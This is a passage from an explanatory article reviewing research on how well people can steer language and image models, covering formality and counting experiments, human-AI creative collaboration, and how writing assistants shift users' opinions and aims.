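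Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range of formality within five turns, and all of them leaned toward formal text. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range. In another version of the test, the first request included five sample sentences, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B then covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

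One turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but worse for SmolLM3-3B. A writer who can't get the tone she wants by correcting the model could therefore paste in a few sentences that have it. The examples may have helped partly by giving the models something to copy. In three dialogues that Cheng and colleagues examined closely, Qwen3-4B took the sample sentence nearest to the requested score, kept its theme or style, and changed a few words at a time.

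Feedback worked well in one of these dialogues. The program set a target of 25.65% formality, and the model wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction, the model wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%.

In another dialogue, the target was 96.31% and the first answer scored 99.72%. The program replied four times that the text was too formal. The model told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and then "at once" again. Its scores stayed between 99.62% and 99.72%. This resembles the paraphrase cycle that Wang and colleagues found, even though the model now had its earlier answers and their scores in its context.

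More often, the models overshot the target, so the formality jumped from one side of it to the other instead of settling. In the two-basin example, this happens when corrections are too large for the error. Here the program gave the exact error, but the model couldn't run the classifier, so it had to guess how much a change of wording would alter the score. The model has the same problem when a person asks for "slightly less formal" text, because it can't measure her idea of formality either.

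### More parameters, and other tasks

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all tested without examples, the controllable share of the formality range rose steadily with size. Calibration improved quickly at first, then levelled off between about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while a model choosing a formality at random would miss by 0.33. It is unclear how much feedback these models received, since the paper gives the length of the test as five turns in one place and one turn in another.

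Success on one task was a poor guide to success on the next. With examples, Gemma3-4B could reach 80% of the requested string lengths from 1 to 10 characters. When asked for sentences with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

The simplest task was to write an even or an odd number. Qwen3-4B managed it from every sampled start. SmolLM3-3B was nearly always right, but its result was still "not controllable". In the main experiments the models always chose the most likely token, so the same messages always gave the same answer. With two possible requests, each start allowed only two dialogues, and one failure was enough to remove "even" or "odd" from the controllable set. That standard suits a safety check, where a single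 bad start can matter, but it is stricter than a writer needs, since she can open a new chat if the first one goes wrong.

### Counting objects in pictures

Cheng and colleagues also tested image models with a single prompt and no feedback. They asked for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, for each of 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when asked for more (the correlation was above 0.9), but typically missed the requested number by about 3.5. Results varied widely between kinds of object. Position was harder to control than number, and models asked to put an object in a corner tended to put it in the centre.

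Colour saturation was the clearest case of reach without calibration. Across all the requests, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the whole range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The paper describes saturation as uncontrollable in its main text, but describes these two models as "theoretically controllable" in a caption. The caption is right by the paper's own definition, but the main text better describes what a user would experience, since asking for a vivid picture would hardly help her get one, though she could generate many pictures and choose a vivid one.

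Counting remained difficult in later studies. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Five were commercial, including Gemini, Midjourney and Grok, and their pictures date from January 2025 to July 2026. The score is roughly 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with 15 objects instead of 20 would score about 0.75. For requests of up to 25 objects of one kind, even the best commercial system scored below 0.75. For 76 to 100 objects, none scored above 0.16.

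These scores make ordinary requests look harder than they are, because half of the prompts also asked for qualities such as blurriness, cropping or overlap. Above 50 objects, people often disagreed about the right count, so the measurement itself becomes unreliable.

Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of one possible cause. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects, and the generator places each of n objects in one of these M places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one, so the expected number of visible objects is

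M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With M = 100, a request for 20 objects loses 1.8 of them on average, and a request for 40 loses 6.9, almost four times as many. The loss shrinks if the objects avoid one another. Consistent with this, prompts for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for the other two layouts. The model can't explain why generators sometimes draw too many objects, but it suggests that someone who keeps getting 17 lanterns instead of 20 could ask for four rows of five.

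Grids also helped in *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of number words in image prompts. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, the large model Qwen-Image drew exactly that number in only 14% of pictures, according to an automatic counter that tended to miss objects. When people counted, they found the requested number in 37% of the pictures that formed a complete grid and in 13% of the others.

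### Why optimised prompts succeed where feedback fails

An earlier study, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), seems to show that language models are very easy to control. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each passage, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before it, would make the model continue with the token that came next in the original text. They found one at least 97% of the time with each of Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

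The targets were much easier than those in the formality experiment, because each was a single token that usually fitted the passage. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of possible tokens, they reached only 46% of them with Falcon-7b.

A whole story is much harder to produce with a short prompt. A model that always chooses the most likely token gives one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most V¹⁰ different texts, while there are V⁴⁰⁰ sequences as long as the lighthouse story. Almost all of these sequences are gibberish, but the gap is so large that ten-token prompts can't produce most of the coherent stories either.

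The search also had advantages that no user has. For prompts of four tokens or more, the program used the model's gradients, which indicate how each possible change to the prompt would affect the output. It could try many combinations, including prompts that made no sense. A writer gives feedback in ordinary language, sees only the finished draft and gives up after a few attempts. The 97% result, that a suitable prompt usually exists for a plausible next token, is compatible with the formality experiment, which measured how often one particular style of feedback succeeds.

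Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, come closer to what users do. They asked models to rewrite texts with changes to reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, for example "slightly more formal" or "much shorter". Each property runs from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in four dimensions and a request is a move from one point to another. They divide the error into two parts:

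- *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance the user asked for.
- *Side effects* are the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose the writer wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.4 to 0.8 and keep its formality at 0.4, and the model returns a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The difficulty rose by 0.2 less than the 0.4 she requested, so the miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The text moved √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the side effects are 0.3/0.36 = 0.83.

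Results like this were common. Larger models had less miscalibration, but side effects remained high. Llama-3.3-70B had the fewest, and its median was still 0.72. It also had more trouble with requests that went against the usual association between properties. Its median error was 0.54 when it was asked for a text that was harder to read but less formal, or easier to read but more formal, compared with 0.40 when the request followed the usual association.

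When Chang and colleagues took the best of four rewrites by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the median error was 0.404, lower than for a single rewrite by any model they tested, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites but seldom did, so this is mostly a steerability gap in the sense of Vafa and colleagues. Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to close the gap, because each doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The selection also used the exact target and exact measurements, which a person choosing by eye doesn't have.

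On a simpler version of the task with only difficulty and formality, retraining reduced the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while choosing the best of 128 rewrites without retraining reduced it only to 0.210. A low success rate can therefore reflect how developers trained a model, and a later version of the model may do better with the same feedback.

### What "unreachable" means

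Amo Alonso and Pavone call the part of the formality range that Gemma3-4B didn't reach "provably-not-reachable", meaning that no admissible sequence of interventions can push the model's output there. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that if a value doesn't come up in the samples, then with high confidence fewer than a share p of the sampled kind of interventions produce it. With p = 0.05, one intervention in 25 might still produce a value that the samples missed. If a value comes up once in a thousand attempts, 182 samples will miss it 83% of the time. Detecting values this rare in all ten bins takes about 5,300 dialogues from a single start.

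The sampled interventions were also very uniform. Every formality dialogue used the same request and the same correction, with different numbers filled in. The string-length task had only ten possible requests, so when the model always chose the most likely token, there were only ten different dialogues from each start, and a sample of 182 would mostly be repeats. If a length never came up, a differently worded request or a worked example might still have produced it, as happened in the formality task, where five sample sentences brought supposedly unreachable values within reach of the same model.

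Cheng and colleagues are more careful about this in their list of limitations, where they write that the guarantees hold only for the chosen interventions, starting points and readout. They also mention checking by hand that the extremes of the formality scale were reachable "with some input", though this may only mean that some texts receive those scores.

Dividing the readout finely also makes small differences in coverage hard to interpret. With a margin of 0.1, average word lengths from 2 to 10 letters span 80 bins. If the requests were spread evenly, a model that followed every one perfectly would put only 1.25% of its answers in each bin. That is below the 5% threshold, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee finding any of the bins. This can't explain a result as poor as Qwen3-4B's 7%.

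Mathematical proofs of unreachability do exist, for much smaller systems. Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. Take the layer's output at some position when it receives only the existing text, and let y⊥ be the part of that output that points away from the desired one. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if

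‖y⊥‖ > k × γ

Here γ limits how much each added token can contribute, given the existing text, the layer's weights and a maximum size for the token vectors. No prompt of a given length, tested or not, can produce an output beyond the resulting total limit. A longer prompt raises that limit, so fewer outputs remain impossible. But a full model has many such layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular sentence is impossible to produce.

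The text models in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The formality tests used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the newest models in the rewriting study date from 2025. A current agent that can run code could count characters or measure average word length before it answers, which would remove much of the difficulty of controlling them. It couldn't measure a restrained tone this way, because only the writer can judge whether a draft has it.

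She can use the reasoning behind the sampling bound without running thousands of dialogues. After 10 failures with the same kind of request, she can be 95% confident that such requests work less than 26% of the time, and after 20 failures, less than 14%. The attempts have to be independent, so each needs a new chat and slightly different wording. After 20 failures, it makes more sense to change the kind of intervention, by adding a sample paragraph or writing the difficult sentence herself, than to ask again.

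## What a human partner changes over many turns

In the formality experiment, a program took the place of the human partner. Real people also add their own ideas, misread drafts and make unrequested changes. Since unsteered loops tend to converge, researchers have tested whether human participants keep the work more varied. They usually measure *collective diversity*, which is how much the pieces made by different people or chains for the same task differ from one another.

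### Stories passed around a network

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues set up networks, each a five-by-five grid of positions. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or a call to GPT-4o at every position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it creatively. All the stories grew out of one short text, in which John can't find his key and then hears his cat playing with it behind the door.

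One network had 625 participants, all human, and another used only GPT-4o. The third was meant to be half human, but the paper's totals imply 254 people and 371 model calls. A separate group of 100 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The AI-only network averaged 3.57, the human-only network 2.48 and the mixed network 2.33.

The AI-only network started with the highest diversity, but its score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixed network's diversity rose by 0.098, more than either other network's, and ended highest. Averaged over the whole experiment, diversity was 0.880 for AI only, 0.860 for the mixed network and 0.823 for people only. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o dropped them and moved toward dreams and the cosmos. Shiiku and colleagues think the mixed network benefited from both habits, because the model added new material and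 people preserved some of the old.

There were only enough participants for one network of each kind. Because stories within a network influence one another, a second mixed network might have developed quite differently. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, found the same decline in AI-only networks and the highest diversity in mixed ones. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, gave part of the benefit without any people.

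### Separate chains from the same prompt

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a different result for AI working alone. They divided writing a short story into six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. A different person did each stage in the all-human chains, while separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did the stages in the all-AI chains. Each condition had about 24 chains, spread over four writing prompts.

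Raters gave the AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. But the AI chains were less diverse, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the human chains. For example, two AI chains on the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for his lost daughter.

Revision narrowed this gap slightly. Between the draft and the final version, diversity fell by 0.11 in the human chains and rose by 0.024 in the AI chains. Some of the decline in the human chains came from revisions that improved the writing. For example, one off-prompt draft described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first conscious experience, which raised its creativity rating from 3.75 to 5.75.

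The small rise for AI may come mostly from changes in wording. Another model classified the changes at each stage, and 44% of GPT-4 Turbo's were paraphrases. People more often removed a story element or gave it a new role.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier network experiment, but in that experiment the human-only network was the least diverse. The studies differ in several ways that could reverse the order:

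| | Shiiku and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | one finished story | four short prompts |
| Task | elaborate on a neighbour's story | plan, write, review and revise |
| Stories compared | those in one network, over five rounds | those from separate chains on one prompt |
| Measure of similarity | shared words, with rare words counting more | embeddings |

The shared starting story probably has a large effect on how similar the stories are. A person who elaborates on the story of John's key has good reason to keep John and the key, so human stories resemble one another. GPT-4o ignored more of the original, so its stories had less in common at first. The writing chains had no shared starting story, so each person could begin with a different plan.

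Counting shared words exaggerates this difference. Two stories about a lost key share "key" and "John" even if one is a comedy and the other a murder mystery. Two stories about a journey to the stars can tell nearly the same plot in different words, and an embedding is more likely to show the similarity.

Diversity within a chain is also different from diversity across chains. Ten chains could all start with the lost key and end with the same journey to the stars, so that each story changes a lot but the final versions are nearly identical. Ten other chains might hardly change but remain different because they began with different plans. With only one AI-only network, Shiiku and colleagues couldn't tell whether another would also have ended with a journey to the stars. Running several networks from several starting stories, and scoring them with both measures, would show which differences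 matter most.

The model's settings probably lowered the AI score in the writing chains. GPT-4 Turbo ran at a fairly low temperature and with the same random seed each time, so chains on the same prompt began under nearly identical conditions. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature and changed the seed for every call, the AI stories became more diverse, but still less so than the human ones.

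### Which stage to give a person

Li and colleagues then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. The final stories had a diversity of 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they reviewed. Every role except reviewing raised diversity significantly above the all-AI level.

The first version was about equally diverse whether a human wrote the plan or the draft. The AI stages that followed reduced diversity by 0.04 after a human plan and by 0.076 after a human draft. A plan's effect may last longer because the plan determines what happens in the story, and the model's revisions mostly reword what is already there. The human drafters also had to work from an AI's plan and may not have been able to depart far from it. Human revision had another advantage, since no model edited the text after the last revision.

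Human reviewers could only comment, and the model often made little use of their comments. But the stories they reviewed had the highest average creativity rating, 5.33, while those revised by humans had the lowest, 4.54. Li and colleagues conclude that human revision somewhat reduces creativity, although the differences among the four roles weren't statistically significant. They recommend human planning as the best balance.

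The comparison gives revising a slight advantage over planning, because each chain had two human revisions but only one human plan. Some of the benefit of a human plan may also come from giving the model a different input each time, so varied plans from another source might achieve part of it. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of roles with the higher temperature and changing seeds.

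Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, also found that it matters whether the idea comes from the person or the AI. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. When AI suggested both a metaphor and an explanation, the metaphors became significantly more alike. When people thought of the metaphor themselves and AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI.

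Only when the researchers included the explanations in the embeddings were the texts that AI had helped to explain also more alike than those written without it. The ideas stayed varied, but their expression moved toward a common style. If the writer of the lighthouse story asks a model to polish her own plot, she may keep an unusual story but lose some of her voice.

Individual writers have little reason to avoid AI ideas, since these raised the creativity ratings of their metaphors. The drawback appears only when someone compares many people's metaphors.

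### When many people use the same model

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how this problem grows as more people adopt AI. Participants wrote either a creative hypothesis, such as why stars might be disappearing one by one, or a story of three to five sentences containing three given words. The researchers varied whether the person or the model supplied the ideas, wrote the draft and produced the final version. They collected about 50 pieces for each combination of task and arrangement, 4,400 in all.

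Let x be the share of people who use AI. Collective diversity is the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_C + 2x(1 − x) D_HC

D_H is the average difference between two pieces written without AI, D_C between two written with it, and D_HC between one of each. Each is multiplied by the chance of drawing that kind of pair. Average quality and effort don't depend on pairs, so they change linearly with x.

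Suppose D_H is 0.60 and D_C is 0.40. If D_HC is also 0.60, diversity falls only to 0.55 when half the people use AI, but to 0.40 when everyone does, so early adoption looks fairly harmless. If D_HC is 0.75, diversity first rises, reaching 0.645 when 30% use AI, and then falls to the same 0.40. The first adopters raise diversity whenever D_HC exceeds D_H, meaning that their work differs more from non-users' work than non-users' works differ from each other.

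Differences between human and AI stories could explain part of the result for mixed networks. In a network about half human, nearly half of all pairs contain one human and one AI story, so diversity can be high even if the stories of each kind are much alike. But *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* found that people's own stories became more diverse in mixed networks than in human-only ones. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues report in *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies* that the AI agents' stories stayed more diverse too. Combining two kinds of story therefore can't be the whole explanation.

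With a single model, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell as adoption increased. Both changes were largest when people copied the model's answer, which Nguyen and colleagues simulated by using the model's answers directly. Quality was higher when the model finalised a person's draft than when a person finalised the model's draft, but having the model finalise saved people hardly any time.

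Nguyen and colleagues also tested two arrangements with more back-and-forth. In one, people wrote from the model's ideas and could ask for new ones. In the other, the model wrote from people's ideas, and people could revise those ideas and request another draft. When everyone wrote from the model's ideas, diversity was higher than without AI for hypotheses and slightly lower for stories. When the model did the writing, diversity was lower than without AI in both tasks. They credit the finer-grained interaction, but both arrangements had it, so who writes the final text seems to matter more.

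The favourable result for AI ideas in Nguyen and colleagues' study seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's. A likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues' model offered several phrases of three to five words, which people still had to develop into a hypothesis or story, whereas the metaphors suggested in Dong and Yakura's study were already nearly finished.

Using several models, each told to write as a different character, such as a fan of crime novels, also helped. In a follow-up, three people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same or a very similar idea:

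| How the hypotheses were produced | Average number of groups |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One model alone | 1.8 |
| Mixed models and characters alone | 7.2 |
| People writing from one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| People writing from mixed models' ideas | 8.5 |

Twenty answers from a single model contained about two ideas, while a mixture of models came close to the human result. Mixing made much less difference when people did the writing. In the main study, it raised diversity by 46% of the human-only level for copied stories, but by only 8% for stories people wrote from AI ideas.

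Dong and Yakura were less successful at imitating a varied group. They gave models the backgrounds of their real participants, including age, education and first language, but used only one model at a time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the diversity of people writing without AI. GPT-4o mini's writing became more diverse at a very high temperature, but about one word in seven was gibberish. A mixture of models with more unusual characters may produce a wider range of writing than one model with realistic ones.

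Nguyen and colleagues also estimate λ, the model's influence on work done with it. The scale runs from 0, where the work resembles what people write alone, to 1, where it resembles what the model writes alone. If we treat such work as a mixture of the two, and x is the share of people who use the model, then the share of AI-like pieces in the population is λx. With λ = 0.25, 80% adoption should therefore affect diversity as much as 20% of people copying the model outright. Formulas that included the model's output and its influence predicted new arrangements with about half the error of a formula based on adoption alone.

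These adoption rates came from combining pieces written under fixed conditions. In another follow-up, participants chose whether to use AI. Half accepted the offer to copy, and diversity was 84% of the human-only level, close to the predicted 83%. Quality was somewhat lower than predicted, perhaps because the people who accept help differ from those who decline it.

### Who brings in lasting novelty

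The adoption study compared finished pieces, so it can't show how a person changes a single story as it is being written. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, recorded such changes at a Danish science museum. Over nine days, visitors took turns with GPT-4o to write 27 stories, each visitor continuing where the last had stopped. The 768 sessions contained 3,230 exchanges. For comparison, the researchers simulated the same number of sessions and exchanges with a second model in the visitors' place.

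To measure how widely the stories ranged, the researchers averaged the embeddings of successive human turns in blocks and calculated the distances between blocks. If a story keeps returning to the same material, the averages become more similar as the blocks grow. The distances shrank more slowly for human visitors than for simulated ones, so the human visitors' stories ranged more widely. But a session lasted only about four exchanges on average, so larger blocks usually combined several visitors. The wider range may come as much from new people arriving as from how any one person writes.

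Fundal and colleagues then asked whose new ideas persisted, using three measures in bits per token:

- *Novelty* is how surprising a turn is, given the 128 tokens before it.
- *Transience* is how surprising the next 128 tokens are, given the turn.
- *Resonance* is novelty minus transience.

Visitors' turns were more novel than GPT-4o's. Each additional bit of novelty was associated with 0.973 bits more resonance for visitors and 0.842 for the model. Fundal and colleagues conclude that surprising turns tend to have a lasting influence, and that people's surprising turns have more of it than the model's.

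The arithmetic doesn't support the claim about persistence. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so even if novelty had no effect on what followed, each bit of it would still add one bit of resonance. A slope of 0.973 means that transience rose by about 0.027 bits for each bit of novelty, and a slope of 0.842 means about 0.158. More surprising turns were therefore followed by slightly less predictable text, though the effect was smaller for visitors. Visitors' turns also had higher transience on average, which by the study's definition means that they persisted less.

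The study is better evidence that people introduced unexpected material than that this material survived. The higher novelty may also be partly an artefact, because it was measured with a language model, which may predict another model's prose more easily than a person's. A more direct test of survival would compare how predictable the later text is with and without a particular turn in the context. If a visitor introduces a dragon and the dragon is still there ten turns later, removing the visitor's turn should make the later text harder to predict.

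### Influencing the path and choosing its end

A varied set of stories doesn't show that anyone got the story they wanted. If ten people all successfully copy the same picture, their pictures have no diversity, even though each person had excellent control. A museum visitor can also change the direction of a story without any control over what it has become by closing time.

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked participants to reproduce a picture of an animal by telling GPT-5 in plain language how to change the code for their drawing. In some chains of 15 turns, people chose the better of the latest two versions at each turn and wrote the next instruction. In other chains, GPT-5 did both. Separate raters judged how closely the results resembled the target picture.

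The pictures in both kinds of chain started out about equally good. The human-led ones then improved by 23%, while the AI-led ones got worse. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people, but limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't stop the decline. Pictures also improved when one person completed a whole chain alone, so the gain didn't depend on having different people.

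Mixed chains show most clearly that people can influence a result without controlling it. People influenced the pictures even when they took only a quarter of the turns, and the final pictures were better the more turns they took, with average ratings of 1.85, 2.02 and 2.23 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the turns. But none of these chains improved from start to finish, so even taking three quarters of the turns wasn't enough to bring the pictures steadily closer to the target.

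Choosing between versions gave people part of their control. When Hu and colleagues removed this choice, so that every new version replaced the last, the final rating of human-led pictures fell by 0.44, but it made almost no difference to the AI-led chains. The best division of labour was for people to write the instructions and AI to choose between versions.

Written instructions were the most valuable human contribution to Hu and colleagues' pictures, while written reviews hardly changed the diversity of Li and colleagues' stories. The two results are compatible because a comment can bring each piece closer to a goal without making the pieces differ more from one another. Hu and colleagues' participants also had the target in view at every turn, so they could see what was still wrong.

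## When the person's aim changes during the work

Unlike the people who directed GPT-5's animal drawings, a writer usually has no finished target to check her work against. In control theory, the target is given and the question is how closely a system can be made to follow it, but the writer of the lighthouse story may learn what she wants only by reading drafts she doesn't want. Her comments then lead to new drafts, and reading those changes the standard by which she judges the work.

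### Aims that form in the interaction

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, call this process target emergence. They use "target" to mean whatever determines what counts as success. In their example, a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes only the output, and asking for several rough versions first changes only the procedure. But if the user sees the pictures and realises they would prefer a warm neighbourhood café, the target has changed, and even a perfect picture of a modern coffee shop no longer counts as a success.

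A target can emerge in three ways:

- It is *revealed* if the person already had it but couldn't express it. The writer sees a weeping keeper and can finally say that she wants restraint.
- It is *refined* if a vague aim becomes specific without changing direction, as when "restrained" comes to mean short sentences and no tears.
- It is *constituted* if the standard itself is formed or replaced. She set out to write a ghost story and now wants a comedy.

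Fourati and colleagues write the process as

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ_G(Hₜ)

Here Gₜ is the target at turn t, and Hₜ is the history up to that turn, including earlier targets, outputs, actions and evaluations, as well as unobserved influences such as lapses of attention. Φ_G is the rule that produces the next target. It is unrelated to the earlier Φ, which stood for a run of the model.

This equation is notation rather than a finding, since the paper's appendix places no conditions on Φ_G, which need not be computable or even known. The equation fits a writer whose aim never changes, because Φ_G can return her first aim every time. It also fits a writer who changed her mind because she slept badly or because the model talked her into something. It can't distinguish a revealed target from a constituted one either.

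The theory suggests a test. If aims are fixed from the start, a good enough interview should reveal the final aim before any drafting begins. If aims form during the work, people who start with the same aim should end with different ones after seeing different drafts. Fourati and colleagues accept that different final aims wouldn't be proof, since people also change their minds for ordinary reasons.

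Fourati and colleagues also argue that some tasks will need human participation however capable AI becomes. Suppose a system correctly predicts that the user will end up wanting the café and shows it immediately. The user may reject it because they never went through the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the system adds an explanation that persuades the user, Fourati and colleagues count that explanation as a compressed form of the same interaction. This makes their claim hard to refute, since anything that persuades the user counts as interaction.

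They also use a simple random model to show that the chance of predicting a target's whole path falls exponentially with the number of turns. For example, a system that predicts each change with 90% accuracy would get 20 in a row right 12% of the time if its errors were independent. But the system only needs to predict the user's final target, and many paths can lead to the same target.

### How a model can move the aim

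An early picture can limit what a designer looks for afterwards. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants saw an example design and then sketched their own ideas using an image generator, Google Image Search or no support. The researchers counted how many of 14 features of the example reappeared in each sketch. People with the image generator reused more of these features than people with no support. This count doesn't show whether someone is stuck on a feature or has decided that it is good.

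Later work has looked for the cause of design fixation partly in the model. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) treats fixation as something that can occur in both the AI system and the designer, and examines how the two are related. *Inkspire* shows designers AI images in a rougher, unfinished form that is meant to prompt new ideas.

Suggestions can also change opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who took several minutes over their paragraphs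 were influenced as well, so haste doesn't explain the effect.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by some of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes them. In the first experiment, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward the position it favoured, while those who wrote without it did not. Warning participants about the bias made no difference, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Nobody knows whether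 the change lasts.

Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Williams-Ceci, who led the study, makes the weaker claim that opinions shifted "even including" these people. The average could have shifted with them included even if their own opinions hadn't changed. Such an effect doesn't require writing with an assistant. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which those who saw an AI summary above or among search results reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who saw none.

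*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how suggestions enter a text, using 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviews with 19 new participants. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay by 3.97. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned the topic, about 50% would mention it after seeing a suggestion. When only the words people wrote themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to 29%.

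These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued what the person had already written, so someone writing about loneliness would have received more suggestions about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

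The interviews suggest many writers asked themselves "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?" One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues compare this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Simon also observed that people adjust what they consider good enough as they learn what they can get.

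Style can change in the same way. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on money and happiness, essays written largely by the model contained about half as many pronouns as those written without it, a sign of less personal writing. Writers who relied heavily on the model were about as satisfied as everyone else, so a satisfaction score would not have revealed the change.

### A falling error without any steering

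Suppose a story's tone again runs from −1 (cosy) to +1 (dark). The writer wants 0.8 and the first draft is at −0.2, so the error is 1. Let xₜ be the tone of the draft and gₜ the tone she wants. In this invented example, the draft moves a share k of the way toward her aim at each turn, and her aim moves a share a of the way toward the draft:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(gₜ − xₜ)

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + a(xₜ − gₜ)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each turn multiplies the error by 1 − k − a, so how the error changes from turn to turn depends only on the sum of k and a. The draft and the aim finally meet at (k·g₀ + a·x₀)/(k + a), which depends on each of them, not only on their sum.

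| k (draft moves) | a (aim moves) | Error after five turns | Final tone | Distance from the original aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.2 | 1 |

In the last row she has steered nothing, since the draft is as cosy as it was at the start. Yet her error has fallen as fast as in the first row, where she got everything she asked for. A researcher who only asks participants how close the result is to what they want could not tell the four cases apart. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people a fixed goal image.

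Scoring the story against her original aim doesn't solve the problem either. She may have learned from the drafts that a cosy story suits her plot better, in which case a distance of 0.75 isn't a failure. Or she may still want 0.8 but have stopped expecting it, in which case her aim is the same and she is tolerating a larger error.

### Separating learning, persuasion and settling

A study could try to separate these explanations by recording aims before the work and asking about them again at several points:

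1. A few weeks before the session, participants read a premise, describe the story they would want, and rank a dozen sample passages by how well they fit it. They also mark the worst passage they would still accept.
2. The researchers randomly give them a model whose early drafts lean cosy, a model whose early drafts lean dark, or no model. A further group receives drafts made in response to someone else's comments, and learns this only afterwards.
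3. After the session, everyone ranks the passages again and marks the worst acceptable one. Independent judges compare each final story with the original description.
4. Participants then read drafts that lean the other way, learn how the researchers chose the early ones, and rank the passages once more.
5. Weeks later, they choose between their final story and a version written to their original description, without being told which is which.

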